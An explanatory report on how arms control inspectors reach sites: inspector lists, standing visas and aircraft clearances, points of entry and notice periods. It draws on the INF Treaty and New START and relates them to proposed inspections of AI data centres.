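# Getting inspectors to the site: visas, inspector lists, aircraft clearances and points of entry

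## The steps between a demand for inspection and arrival at the site

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign officials to a site to check whether a state is keeping an agreement. The inspected state is the one that has the site on its territory or under its control. Inspectors have counted missiles under some arms control treaties, and they sample chemicals or monitor nuclear material under others. The inspectorate, the body that sends them, may belong to one state or to an international organisation. Using a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) found in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that agreements between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors in a little under half of cases.

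A day's delay may not matter much for a routine visit to a declared factory, but it matters a great deal for a challenge inspection, which takes place on short notice at a site suspected of a breach, whether or not the state has declared it. If the team has to wait two weeks for visas, the inspected state has time to remove whatever it doesn't want inspectors to see. Arms control negotiators have therefore tried to settle visas, flights and border checks before anyone plans a particular inspection.

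The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, because proposed agreements to limit its development would need inspectors to reach data centres in other countries. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with challenge inspections of suspected sites. Speed would matter there too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that a regime that catches a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning".

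### One inspection, in order

An inspection starts with a demand, which is a formal request or decision to inspect. The inspectorate itself decides on routine visits, but the demand for a challenge inspection usually comes from a government that suspects another of a violation.

*Three Types of Inspections*, a fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that inspects under the treaty banning those weapons, describes these steps. For a routine inspection, the OPCW picks a facility from a confidential schedule and sends warning orders to the inspectors it has chosen. The team leader divides up the work, and the inspectors test and pack their equipment, check their visas, and read the state's declarations about the site and the reports of earlier teams. The head of the OPCW signs the mandate authorising the inspection, and the organisation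 notifies the inspected state. These steps take days or weeks, but a team sent on a challenge inspection must complete much the same list in far less time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the inspectorate's notice to state the type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, the place and estimated time of arrival, and the means of travel. For a special flight, the notice must also include the aircraft's clearance, so a team using its own aeroplane needs that clearance by the time the inspectorate sends the notice.

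The team then flies to the inspected state. If airline timetables are too slow, it uses a non-scheduled aircraft that the inspectorate owns or charters. The inspectorate sends the state a flight plan, which the state must approve before the aircraft leaves the last airfield outside the state's airspace.

The team lands at a point of entry, an airport or other place named in advance where inspectors must enter the country. Officials there receive the inspectors' mandate and check their equipment against an approved list. The inspected state has a fair reason to look closely, since the equipment could include tools for espionage. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, its officials may exclude any item that does not match its description or that lacks the documents and devices proving its identity.

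From there the hosts escort the inspectors to the site. Treaties commonly set a transfer limit, the maximum time the inspected state may take over this leg, because the escorts could otherwise delay the team. At the site the staff brief the inspectors, and the OPCW counts a routine inspection as begun only when the briefing ends. In a challenge inspection the hosts take the team to the Chemical Weapons Convention's "final perimeter", a boundary around the site that the two sides may still have to agree on.

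### Why ordinary permission amounts to a veto

People and aircraft need the inspected state's permission to enter, which states ordinarily grant case by case. A consulate considers each visa application separately, and a government can usually refuse one without giving much of a reason.

The rules for aircraft are stricter. Every state has sovereignty over its airspace, and international air law bars another country's state aircraft from entering without authorisation. Governments generally negotiate that authorisation through diplomats, one flight at a time. State aircraft include military, customs and police aircraft, and some governments define the category more broadly. Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence includes aircraft that a state owns or has at its disposal and uses only for public interest missions, which might well cover a jet that a government charters for its inspectors.

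The waits for aircraft clearance are long for a short-notice inspection, even between countries on good terms. Foreign state aircraft need State Department clearance to enter American airspace, according to the FAA notice *Diplomatic Clearances*. Serbia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires a written request, with a diplomatic note, at least 72 hours before the flight. Global Affairs Canada's *State, military or scientific overflight authorization* gives a normal period of three business days, with exceptions only for specific circumstances such as unforeseeable government business. The Federation of American Scientists reports that approval for a special flight into the Soviet Union usually took up to 30 days. American inspectors avoided that wait once the two governments agreed standing clearances for flights under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

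Under rules like these, a state can block an inspection without openly refusing it. It can leave an application unprocessed, ask for a missing form, or query the aircraft's route, and each of these has an innocent explanation. Unless the treaty sets a deadline for the visa or the clearance, the inspectorate will struggle to argue that the delay is a breach. The authorities also learn from the application who is coming and roughly when, perhaps well before any formal notice.

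Domestic inspectors face a milder version of this problem. OSHA (1980), the US workplace safety agency, recounted a Supreme Court ruling on employers who turn inspectors away. The Court accepted that such an employer might correct or disguise violations while the inspector got a warrant, but it was not persuaded that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise, and it required the warrant anyway. International inspectors usually have no judge to ask, so instead of a warrant they must rely on consent that the inspected state gave earlier, when no particular site was in question.

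### Five standing arrangements

Treaties record that earlier consent in several forms. One is the inspector list, which names the people the inspected state has accepted before any demand. In a process called designation, the inspectorate proposes names, with nationalities and qualifications, and the state accepts or objects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that does not reply by the deadline is treated as having accepted the names. It may object to a listed inspector later, but it may not remove anyone from a team once it has been notified of that team's inspection. The list lets the inspectorate choose a team faster, because it already knows whom it can send. It also means that disputes about individuals take place when no inspection depends on the outcome.

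An inspector whom the state has accepted still needs a visa to travel. The state can issue a standing visa before any demand for inspection, allowing repeated entry over a fixed period. The inspector then does not have to wait for the consulate to process a visa after a demand is made.

The equivalent for aircraft is a standing diplomatic clearance number. The inspected state issues it once and the inspectorate quotes it on every flight plan, so no flight needs a new diplomatic approval. The state keeps some control because it still approves each flight plan and agrees the air routes beforehand.

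Naming the points of entry in advance shortens the flight and the border formalities, because the inspectorate can plan its routes and the hosts know where to post their officials. The choice of entry points also determines how far the team must travel after landing. A large country could comply with such a rule by naming a single remote airport, but this would lengthen every transfer. For this reason, the inspectorate under the Chemical Weapons Convention must raise the matter with any state whose points of entry are too few for timely inspections.

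Pre-positioned equipment is gear that the inspectorate stores before any demand for inspection. It may be kept at a point of entry, in a regional office, or at a gateway, which is a base in a third country or region where teams assemble before the last flight. Pre-positioning cuts the time for packing and freight, and inspectors with only hand luggage may be able to take an ordinary airline. If the equipment is stored at the point of entry and the hosts have already examined and sealed it, the equipment check can be shorter too.

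### A simple model of the hours

How much any of these arrangements saves depends on what else is holding the team up. Suppose that the inspectorate notifies the inspected state at the moment of the demand. Two periods then run side by side. One is the notice period, *N*, the minimum time the treaty allows between the notice and the team's arrival at the point of entry. The other, *P*, is the time the inspectorate needs to assemble a team, obtain clearance and fly. The team arrives when the longer of the two has run out. The equipment check, *E*, and the transfer, *T*, come after that:

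time from demand to site = max(*N*, *P*) + *E* + *T*

The numbers in the table are invented. The notice period is 10 hours. The team needs 6 hours to assemble and 8 to fly, the equipment check takes 2 hours, and the transfer takes 6. With standing visas and a standing clearance number, getting permission adds no time. In the last row, the team assembles while it waits for permission to fly.

| Invented case | Assemble, obtain clearance and fly | Arrival at point of entry | Arrival at site |
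|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions, distant headquarters | 14 hours | hour 14 | hour 22 |
| Standing permissions, gateway 2 hours' flight away | 8 hours | hour 10 | hour 18 |
| Distant headquarters, flight permission takes 72 hours | 80 hours | hour 80 | hour 88 |

In the top row, the flight takes longer than the treaty's notice period, so cutting the notice from 10 hours to 5 would not get the team there any sooner. Moving the team to a gateway shortens the flight by 6 hours but saves only 4 overall, because the notice period is then longer than the flight. If each flight needs its own permission, the other figures hardly matter.

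The inspectorate can also delay the notice. In the top row, it must give the inspected state 10 hours' notice and needs 14 hours to reach the site, so it could send the notice at hour 4 without arriving any later. This works only if the preparations don't reveal the visit, as applying for a visa or flight clearance would. Standing permissions remove the need for these applications, so they help preserve surprise as well as save time.

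### Total notice and site warning

The model so far leaves out what the inspected state knows during this time. Total notice is the time from when the state learns that inspectors are coming until they reach the site. Site warning is the time from when it learns which site they will inspect until they reach it. If the notice names the site, the two are equal, at 22 hours in the top row of the table. If the team names the site only on landing, total notice is still 22 hours, but site warning drops to 8 hours, the time for the equipment check and the transfer. Site warning would also be 8 hours in the bottom row, even though the state has known for more than three days that inspectors were coming.

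Treaties differ on when inspectors must name the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet teams inspecting American missile bases in Western Europe named the site only after flying to a point of entry in the host country. The general rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention require the site to be included in the notice of inspection. Naming the site late is most useful where a country has many possible sites, because a government with only one suspicious building will guess the destination as soon as it hears of the flight.

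Site warning, the notice a state gets of which site inspectors will visit, determines what it can hide, because hiding something mostly requires people at the site to move it, cover it or switch it off. A government that knows only that inspectors are coming must either disrupt all its sensitive sites or guess which one they will choose. Once it knows the site, it can put all its effort there. Staff can remove papers in minutes and drive away a truck-mounted missile in an hour or two, but they can't move a production hall. Inspectors can count on finding only what takes longer to remove than the site warning allows.

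The effect on a state's incentives can be put more exactly. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, cited the belief that the Soviet Union would use any means it had to keep an inspection from catching a violation, and asked whether inspections could deter cheating all the same. In their model a state values undetected cheating at 1 and a false accusation at 0. Getting caught is worth *V2* to it, and complying in peace is worth *V3*. The other side responds to real cheating with probability *x*, and leaves a compliant state alone with probability *y*. The state does better to comply as long as

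*x*(1 − *V2*) + *y* *V3* > 1

Site warning affects *x* because the more time a state has to clear a site, the less often cheating leads to a response. If the left side falls below 1, the state gains from cheating on average. A harsher penalty lowers *V2*, but this can only partly make up for the loss, because when *x* is close to zero the penalty is almost never imposed.

Warning time has to be counted from when the government learns of the destination, even if the people at the site learn later, because a government that is hiding something will telephone them at once. An honest government may wait a few hours. In the United States, once the notice has arrived, the State Department decides when to tell a facility that it faces a challenge inspection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*.

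Hosts have a legitimate need for time to find escorts and interpreters and to arrange transport. But a cheating host can also use the total notice to order every secret site in the country to stop work until the inspectors have gone home. It loses a day or two of production each time it does this, and the order has to reach many people, any of whom might talk.

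## The INF Treaty: the first standing clearances for inspection flights, 1987 to 2001

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 1 June 1988, the two countries had three years to destroy these missiles and the right to inspect each other for thirteen. They began with baseline inspections to check the inventories they had exchanged. The United States had 60 days to visit some 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Permission to fly usually took up to 30 days, and under that procedure a single change of plan could have used up half the inspection period.

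The rules that removed this wait are in the treaty's Inspection Protocol, which the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces in full.

### Names, visas and a clearance number

Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each government had to give the other a list of aircrew, a list of inspectors for short visits, and a list of inspectors who would live beside a missile factory and watch its gates. Each list could name no more than 200 people.

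The receiving government had 20 days to review the names. It could reject any resident monitor simply by calling the person unacceptable, probably because monitors would spend weeks at a time next to a missile plant. The State Department's analysis for the Senate, part of the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), concluded that the government had no initial right to refuse anyone on the other two lists, which covered aircrew and short-visit inspectors.

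A government could still have an inspector removed from the list later for a criminal offence on its territory, an earlier expulsion, or a breach of the inspection rules. It decided for itself whether one of these grounds applied, and the other side had to remove the name at once. In principle, a government could have used this power to stop inspections, but a short-notice team had at most ten members, so it would have had to disqualify nearly everyone on a full list of 200.

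Each side had to issue visas within 30 days of receiving the list, and the visas had to be valid for at least 24 months. The Protocol set no separate deadline for renewals, although two-year visas would need renewing several times before inspections ended in 2001.

Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, each government had to give the other the standing diplomatic clearance number for its inspection flights. In return, the aircraft had to keep to established international airways that both sides had agreed on.

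According to the analysis in the White House message, a government that delayed an inspection by missing any of these deadlines would violate the treaty.

The Protocol also named eleven points of entry, two each in the United States and the Soviet Union and one in each of seven allied countries with missile sites. American teams entered the Soviet Union through Moscow or Ulan-Ude, a city near Lake Baikal. Soviet teams landed at Dulles airport outside Washington or at Travis Air Force Base in California. In both superpowers, a team had to use the entry point closest to the site it planned to inspect.

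A government could change its points of entry, but the change took effect only five months after it told the other side, so it could not respond to an unwelcome inspection notice by moving the arrival airport somewhere less convenient. The delay also gave the inspectorate time to move its staff and equipment from the old airport. When the Soviet Union broke up, leaving some sites in newly independent countries, the parties added Minsk, Almaty and Kiev as points of entry, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The US government had set up the agency in January 1988 as the American inspectorate for the treaty.

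### From notice to site in 29 hours

For a short-notice inspection, the inspecting government sent its notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices in Washington and Moscow that worked around the clock. The notice had to arrive at least 16 hours before the team was due at the point of entry, and the receiving side had one hour to acknowledge it. New START, the later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required more advance notice. The INF notice included the point of entry, the arrival time and the names of everyone on the inspection team and in the aircrew. It left out the site but included the time when the team would name it.

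The inspectorate filed the flight plan separately, at least six hours before the aircraft left its last airfield outside the country. The plan carried the clearance number and the fixed note "Inspection aircraft. Priority clearance processing required." The inspected state had to ensure the plan was approved at least three hours before departure, so that the team could land on time. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted this requirement in nearly the same wording. As long as the last flight took less than ten hours, the six-hour rule did not delay the team, because the inspectorate could send the notice first, then file the plan, and still meet both deadlines.

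After landing, the team had to wait at least four hours before naming the site, and could wait up to 24. During the baseline the upper limit was 48 hours. Once the announced hour came, the hosts had nine hours to get the team to the site. If the team landed exactly 16 hours after the notice, a short-notice inspection ran like this:

| Step | Site named as early as possible | Site named as late as possible |
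|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives | hour 0 | hour 0 |
| Team lands at the point of entry | hour 16 | hour 16 |
| Team names the site | hour 20 | hour 40 |
| Hosts must have stopped missiles leaving the site | hour 21 | hour 41 |
| Latest arrival at the site | hour 29 | hour 49 |
| Latest start of the inspection, after a briefing | hour 30 | hour 50 |

Total notice was therefore at least 29 hours if the hosts used their full nine hours, but warning of the site was only nine hours in either column. The team could name the site before the announced hour but gained nothing by doing so, because the nine hours still ran from the hour in the notice. The two governments settled that point in December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, available from the Federation of American Scientists.

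Nine hours was plenty of time to drive away a truck-mounted missile such as the Soviet SS-20, the weapon that had worried NATO most. The negotiators therefore required the hosts, within an hour of the time for naming the site, to stop any missile, launcher or related equipment covered by the treaty from leaving. This freeze depended on the hosts' compliance until the inspectors arrived. But a government that broke it would have had to drive large vehicles out of a known base, possibly in view of satellites that the treaty forbade it to obstruct.

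The Soviet authorities could also narrow down the inspection site from the airport named in the notice. If it was Moscow, they knew the team was not going to Siberia. That still left 72 missile bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*.

A more serious limit was that inspectors could visit only sites on the exchanged lists, including those that had since closed. The treaty did not allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites, so inspectors could not check an unlisted warehouse for missiles, however quickly they travelled. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspectorate, said this was not an "anytime/anywhere" system.

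### Daily flights to Moscow

According to Joseph Harahan's official history, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments held technical talks in the spring of 1988 on carrying out flights under the Protocol. They agreed on standard routes and clearances to replace the separate approval of each flight. The aircraft received standing call signs so that controllers could recognise inspection flights.

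They also gave up the usual requirement that a pilot or navigator from the host country fly on each aircraft. During the baseline inspections, flights went in and out of Moscow every day and Ulan-Ude every other day, so supplying them would have been a heavy burden. The formal justification in the 1989 memorandum was that the aircraft would stay on established airways and so did not need an escort on board. The exception was American military flights carrying cargo to the missile factory at Votkinsk. Soviet navigators boarded those flights at Moscow for the leg to the airport at Izhevsk, near Votkinsk.

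The clearance covered only four types of American military transport, the C-130, C-141, C-9 and T-43, and three types of Soviet aircraft, the IL-62, TU-134 and TU-154. The memorandum later allowed two much larger cargo aircraft, the American C-5 and the Soviet AN-124, but each of their flights needed 20 days' notice and a new list of crew members, who received single-entry visas. That much notice was acceptable for a planned delivery of equipment but too long for a surprise inspection. Inspectors could also arrive on scheduled airlines, which already had permission to fly.

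The two sides could adjust these details without sending the treaty back for ratification. They did so with 16 amendments to the memorandum over the 13 years of inspections, according to a US government summary from International Information Programs.

The American inspectorate sent its inspectors through gateways at Frankfurt in West Germany and Yokota Air Base near Tokyo. Most inspectors met in Washington and flew to Frankfurt together. Staff there formed them into ten-person teams, issued the permitted equipment and gave final instructions before the flight to Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Organization*. Staff at Yokota did the same for teams going to Ulan-Ude.

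One team bound for the eastern Soviet Union had travelled 10,880 kilometres by the time it rested at the Yokota gateway, and Ulan-Ude was another 3,000 kilometres away, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because the team's members already had visas, the first leg required nothing from the Soviet authorities. The inspectorate could therefore get inspectors across the ocean, rested and equipped before it had to give the 16-hour notice.

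During the 60-day baseline, the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Yokota to Ulan-Ude. It also carried Soviet teams and their escorts to American bases. Only five flights in the whole operation failed to go as scheduled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*.

The operation also needed staff. The treaty provided for accredited diplomats to meet each arriving aircraft, so the State Department opened a special unit in the Moscow embassy, with an outpost in a hotel in Ulan-Ude. At the busiest times, fewer than 15 of the inspectorate's 120 staff were in Washington.

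### Equipment under two keys

Most of the equipment was simple enough to carry by hand. An American team took tape measures, four portable scales, two Polaroid cameras, torches, compasses, tamper-indicating seals and a radiation detector, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*. It needed little else because the inspectors were looking for objects at least as large as a missile stage or a launcher. They could not use the cameras themselves, so if something looked doubtful, they asked the escorts to photograph it, and each side kept a print.

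The hosts examined everything the team brought in before it left the point of entry. If they thought an item could be used for something other than inspection, such as spying, the team leader could try to persuade them otherwise. If that failed, the item stayed behind and both sides put their views in writing for their governments to consider. The Protocol gave the hosts no right to cancel the inspection over a disputed item.

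Inspectors could also leave equipment at the point of entry between visits. They packed it in containers with their own locks and seals and put the containers in a secure store that only both sides together could open. This "dual key" arrangement addressed the inspectors' concern that the hosts might tamper with their instruments while they were away, and the hosts' concern that foreign equipment might come and go without their knowledge.

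The arrangement mattered most for radiation detectors. The Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases to hold the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. Parts of the two missiles looked alike, but an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different amounts of radiation. A detector that could tell them apart might also reveal other things about a warhead, so the hosts had good reason to examine the detector closely.

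Under the memorandum, the inspecting side first brought in three detectors. The hosts chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it, while the other two went into storage. Because the hosts chose, it was harder for the inspecting side to give them a harmless detector and hide a modified one. After the hosts had approved the type and examined the stored devices, each new team had up to four hours to check the seals and test the detectors. Teams had to wait at least four hours before naming the site anyway, so this check need not have delayed the inspection.

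Storing detectors in advance helped prevent delays. The hosts had up to five days to examine any additional detector meant for storage. If none of the stored detectors worked, the team could use one it had brought, but examining it could postpone the naming of the site by up to 12 hours.

### Permission from third countries

The United States could not by itself promise Soviet inspectors entry to Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands or West Germany. These allies hosted American missiles or their support facilities but were not parties to the treaty. Three days after the signing in Washington, all five consented to inspections on their territory in a separate agreement with the United States. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, consented to American inspections in diplomatic notes.

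The allies' deadlines were tighter than those in the treaty. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the allies agreed to issue visas within 25 days of receiving the lists, although the treaty gave the United States 30. They would approve a flight plan within 90 minutes, although the treaty could leave as little as three hours for this. The margin gave Washington some time to pass messages between Moscow and an allied capital such as Rome without missing its own treaty deadlines. Each ally also had to keep an office open day and night to receive notices.

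In exchange the allies kept some control. They guided the aircraft through their airspace, chose the route from the airport to the base and could send their own people with the escorts. In certain circumstances they could reject a named inspector. A Soviet inspection in Europe therefore depended on a third government as well as on Washington, and any of the five allies could have delayed one.

### Nine hours from Dulles

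The transfer limit demanded a lot of the hosts. A Soviet team landing at Dulles could choose among five sites in the eastern half of the United States. One, a factory in Maryland, was easy to reach by road. The other four, Fort Sill in Oklahoma, Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, an ammunition plant in Texas and a launch complex at Cape Canaveral in Florida, each required a flight and then a bus journey. The American escorts did not know which site the team would inspect until the team leader told them.

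The Air Force therefore agreed to carry the teams as a priority, with spare aircraft ready in case one broke down. In June 1988 the inspectorate rehearsed by flying American and Soviet reporters from Dulles to Redstone Arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reported that the exercise went smoothly, though the organisers had spent more than a week preparing it. In a real inspection, they would have 16 hours to get ready for the team and nine to deliver it. The Soviet Union had a bigger task because it had to keep aircraft available to reach any of its 72 western sites from Moscow.

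A host that wanted to gain time could have blamed a delay on the weather or a faulty engine. If the delay made the team late, the treaty let the inspecting side choose between cancelling and going ahead. A cancelled inspection did not count against that side's annual quota, which was 20 short-notice visits in each of the first three years, 15 in each of the next five and 10 in each of the last five. The inspectors could use the visit later but would have lost the surprise, so a host with something to move might still have found the delay worthwhile.

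There is little sign that either government tried this. The United States delivered every Soviet team on time during the baseline inspections. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, each side had carried out 105 short-notice inspections by June 1994, the full number that the quotas allowed for the first six years. Richter found no record of major problems with these inspections before they ended on 31 May 2001.

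The standing clearances helped, because the baseline flights could hardly have run daily without them. But both governments also wanted the treaty to work, and each had inspectors waiting to visit the other. A government that blocked a flight could expect the other to do the same. The INF record is therefore good evidence that standing clearances can save weeks when rival governments both want inspections, but we can infer little from it about how well they would work if one side wanted the inspections to stop.

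### The permanent monitors at Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors lived at two sites, so they did not have to travel there at short notice. Up to 30 Americans were based outside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors outside a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. They patrolled the perimeter and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Votkinsk needed constant watching because it still assembled the SS-25, which had a stage much like one on the banned SS-20.

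Relief teams and supplies still had to cross the border, but they could travel on a slower schedule. The inspectorate gave seven days' notice before it rotated staff and at least ten days' notice of equipment shipments. The worst dispute was over an X-ray scanner that the Americans had installed at Votkinsk to look inside railcars. In March 1990 the Soviet side refused to let it scan three cars carrying missile stages because, it said, the two governments had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. For several days the inspectors had to rely on looking and measuring by hand. The American secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, both governments sent experts to the plant, and after five days of meetings the Soviet side agreed that the scanner could operate.

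## New START: agreed procedures, and their breakdown over visas and airspace

The INF inspections ended in 2001, but American and Russian teams kept inspecting each other's missile bases under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the other's declared numbers. Ten could be "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight could be "Type Two", mostly at sites such as storage depots and repair plants.

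The travel arrangements worked for nine years. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections, about as many as the quotas allowed, when the pandemic halted them in March 2020. No New START inspection took place after that. The total of 328 comes from *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a chronology from the American Society of International Law.

### Names, aircraft and routes

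Each government named two points of entry and listed the sites that inspectors would reach from each. It could put up to 300 of its own citizens on its inspector list, 100 more than under the INF Treaty. The host could object to an inspector only if the person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion, or had already lost a place on the list for breaking the inspection rules.

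The rule for aircrew was much looser, since the host could reject any crew member it found unacceptable. In theory, a government could have grounded the other side's aircraft by rejecting one crew after another, though the inspectors could still have flown commercially.

The negotiators set the deadlines for lists and visas by counting back from the first inspection, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. Inspections could begin 60 days after the treaty took effect, so the governments had 25 days to exchange lists and another 30 to issue visas, with five days to spare. Later each side could amend its list every 45 days, adding no more than 30 inspectors at a time. This limit probably kept the host's vetting work manageable, but it meant replacing a full list would take more than a year.

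Aircraft went through a similar process. Each side notified the other of the types it meant to use, and a type counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, later changes to aircraft types or points of entry took effect after three months. Under the INF Treaty, a change of entry point had taken five months.

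New START kept the INF Treaty's standing clearance numbers and its three-hour deadline for approving flight plans. Inspection aircraft used the call sign "START" followed by a three-digit number, in the odd hundreds for American flights and the even hundreds for Russian ones. They followed routes recorded in the treaty's database. The host could change the routes to its own points of entry only with 30 days' notice.

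Inspectors could also take a scheduled flight to any entry point with airline service, although the treaty's protections for inspection aircraft did not cover airliners. Alternatively, they could share an aircraft with a team flying under the Open Skies Treaty, a separate agreement that allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory.

The equipment rules followed the INF pattern, including the dual-key store at the point of entry. The hosts had to presume that equipment of a model listed in the annex was suitable only for inspection, though they could still argue that someone had modified a particular item.

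American teams prepared at gateways in Darmstadt, Germany, and at Yokota Air Base in Japan, according to the briefing slides *New START Inspection & Escort 101*. Both countries are US allies. A Russian team taking the shortest route from Moscow to Washington had to fly over the Nordic countries and Canada, which are not allied with Russia. This made no practical difference as long as those countries let Russian aircraft through.

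### From notice to site in 60 hours

The inspectorate had to give at least 32 hours' notice of the team's arrival at the point of entry, and send it during normal working hours. The team had up to four hours after landing to name the site, and the hosts then had 24 hours to take the team there. The INF figures in the table are for a short-notice inspection.

| Stage | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
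| Notice to landing, at least | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Landing to naming the site | 4 to 24 hours | up to 4 hours |
| Naming the site to reaching it, at most | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Total with the shortest notice and the longest transfer | 29 to 49 hours | 56 to 60 hours |

The working-hours rule could make the notice period much longer. If a team wanted to land at noon on a Monday, 32 hours earlier would be 4 a.m. on Sunday. If working hours ended at 5 p.m. on Friday, the notice would have to go out by then, about 67 hours before landing. A team could avoid this by arriving later in the week.

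Site warning rose from nine hours to 24. According to the official American analysis, the transfer limit was longer because this allowed the hosts to transport inspectors safely and meant that bad weather or transport trouble made teams miss the deadline less often. Both reasons are plausible for countries of this size, where a base may be a flight and a long drive from the entry point. A deadline is also less useful if honest hosts regularly miss it, because a late arrival then doesn't reveal the host's intentions.

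START I had also allowed more kinds of inspection, including "suspect-site" inspections. These shared an annual quota of 15 with visits to check updated data, and no facility could receive more than two of these visits a year. New START had no suspect-site inspections, and its inspectors could go only to declared and formerly declared sites.

A day's warning was tolerable because the weapons were tracked. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and each government had to notify the other when weapons changed status or location. Satellites could pick up some unannounced movements. Hosts who emptied a base also risked revealing it, because on a Type One inspection the escorts had to tell the team leader how many deployed weapons were there. If fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles were present, the team could pick another base served by the same entry point, or leave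 without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30% for submarine-launched missiles and 70% for bombers.

Warheads are easier to move than missiles, but the inspectors picked the one missile they would check only after they had reached the base and the hosts had declared how many warheads each missile there carried. To be safe, a host that planned to lie would have had to correct every false figure at the base within the 24 hours.

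Once in the country, a team could go on to inspect a second site without a new 32-hour notice, flight or visa. It named the second site before finishing the paperwork at the first, and the hosts again had 24 hours to take the team there, so the total notice was only about a day.

### The pause and the American notice

The two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia had sent its last notice of an inspection in the United States on 25 February that year, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The two sides continued to carry out the treaty's other procedures, including exchanges of data about their forces. They also spent about a year discussing how to restart inspections safely, as Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported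 in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (2022).

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and ordinary flights between Russia and the United States stopped. In June the United States declined to renew the pause on inspections, and it has since maintained that it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from that month.

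In early August the United States notified Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the notice "worked as the trigger" for what followed and looked like "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). Russia quickly responded, announcing in a statement dated 8 August that it was withdrawing all its sites from inspection. The American chronology, however, dates the US notice to 8 August and the Russian response to 9 August.

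Russia cited as its legal basis a clause that let a government temporarily exempt a site in exceptional circumstances. According to the analysis that American officials wrote for the Senate, the negotiators had in mind an air base supporting a military operation, or a site damaged by a natural disaster. They agreed that exemptions should be infrequent and that the operations involved should be unrelated to the strategic relationship between the two countries. Russia applied the clause to its entire nuclear force. In January 2023 the State Department called this invalid because Russia had "not cited any specific conditions at any specific facilities".

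The American reading was written down long before the dispute, which counts in its favor, although it is one side's account of what both had agreed. Winning the legal argument would still not have got inspectors onto the site, because the host could invoke the clause without the other side's approval. It had only to notify the other side through diplomatic channels and explain its reasons.

### Russia's case and the American reply

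In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), Russia's Foreign Ministry explained the decision as a matter of parity, arguing that American inspectors could still reach Russia while Russian inspectors could not reach the United States. It said that normal flights had stopped, that American allies and partners had closed their airspace to the aircraft that carried Russian teams, and that countries where those aircraft might stop on the way had tightened their visa rules for inspectors and crews. The ministry said it had raised the airspace closures with the countries concerned and had received no answer.

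The ministry also complained that Washington wanted to restart inspections "without prior arrangement". Taken literally, this was an objection to the treaty itself, which required 32 hours' notice but no prior arrangement. But after more than two years without inspections, it was reasonable to want to settle some practical questions first, and the two governments had been trying to do so. The ministry also cited COVID-19, pointing to more than 120,000 new American cases a day. This was a weaker argument for barring Americans from Russia, though it might have mattered for Russians travelling to America.

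The State Department replied on 16 August that its sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. State Department (2023) gave a fuller answer in a fact sheet the following March, stating that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and that their aircraft had "viable air routes" to the United States. It added that inspectors could also take commercial flights and that no sanctions stood in the way.

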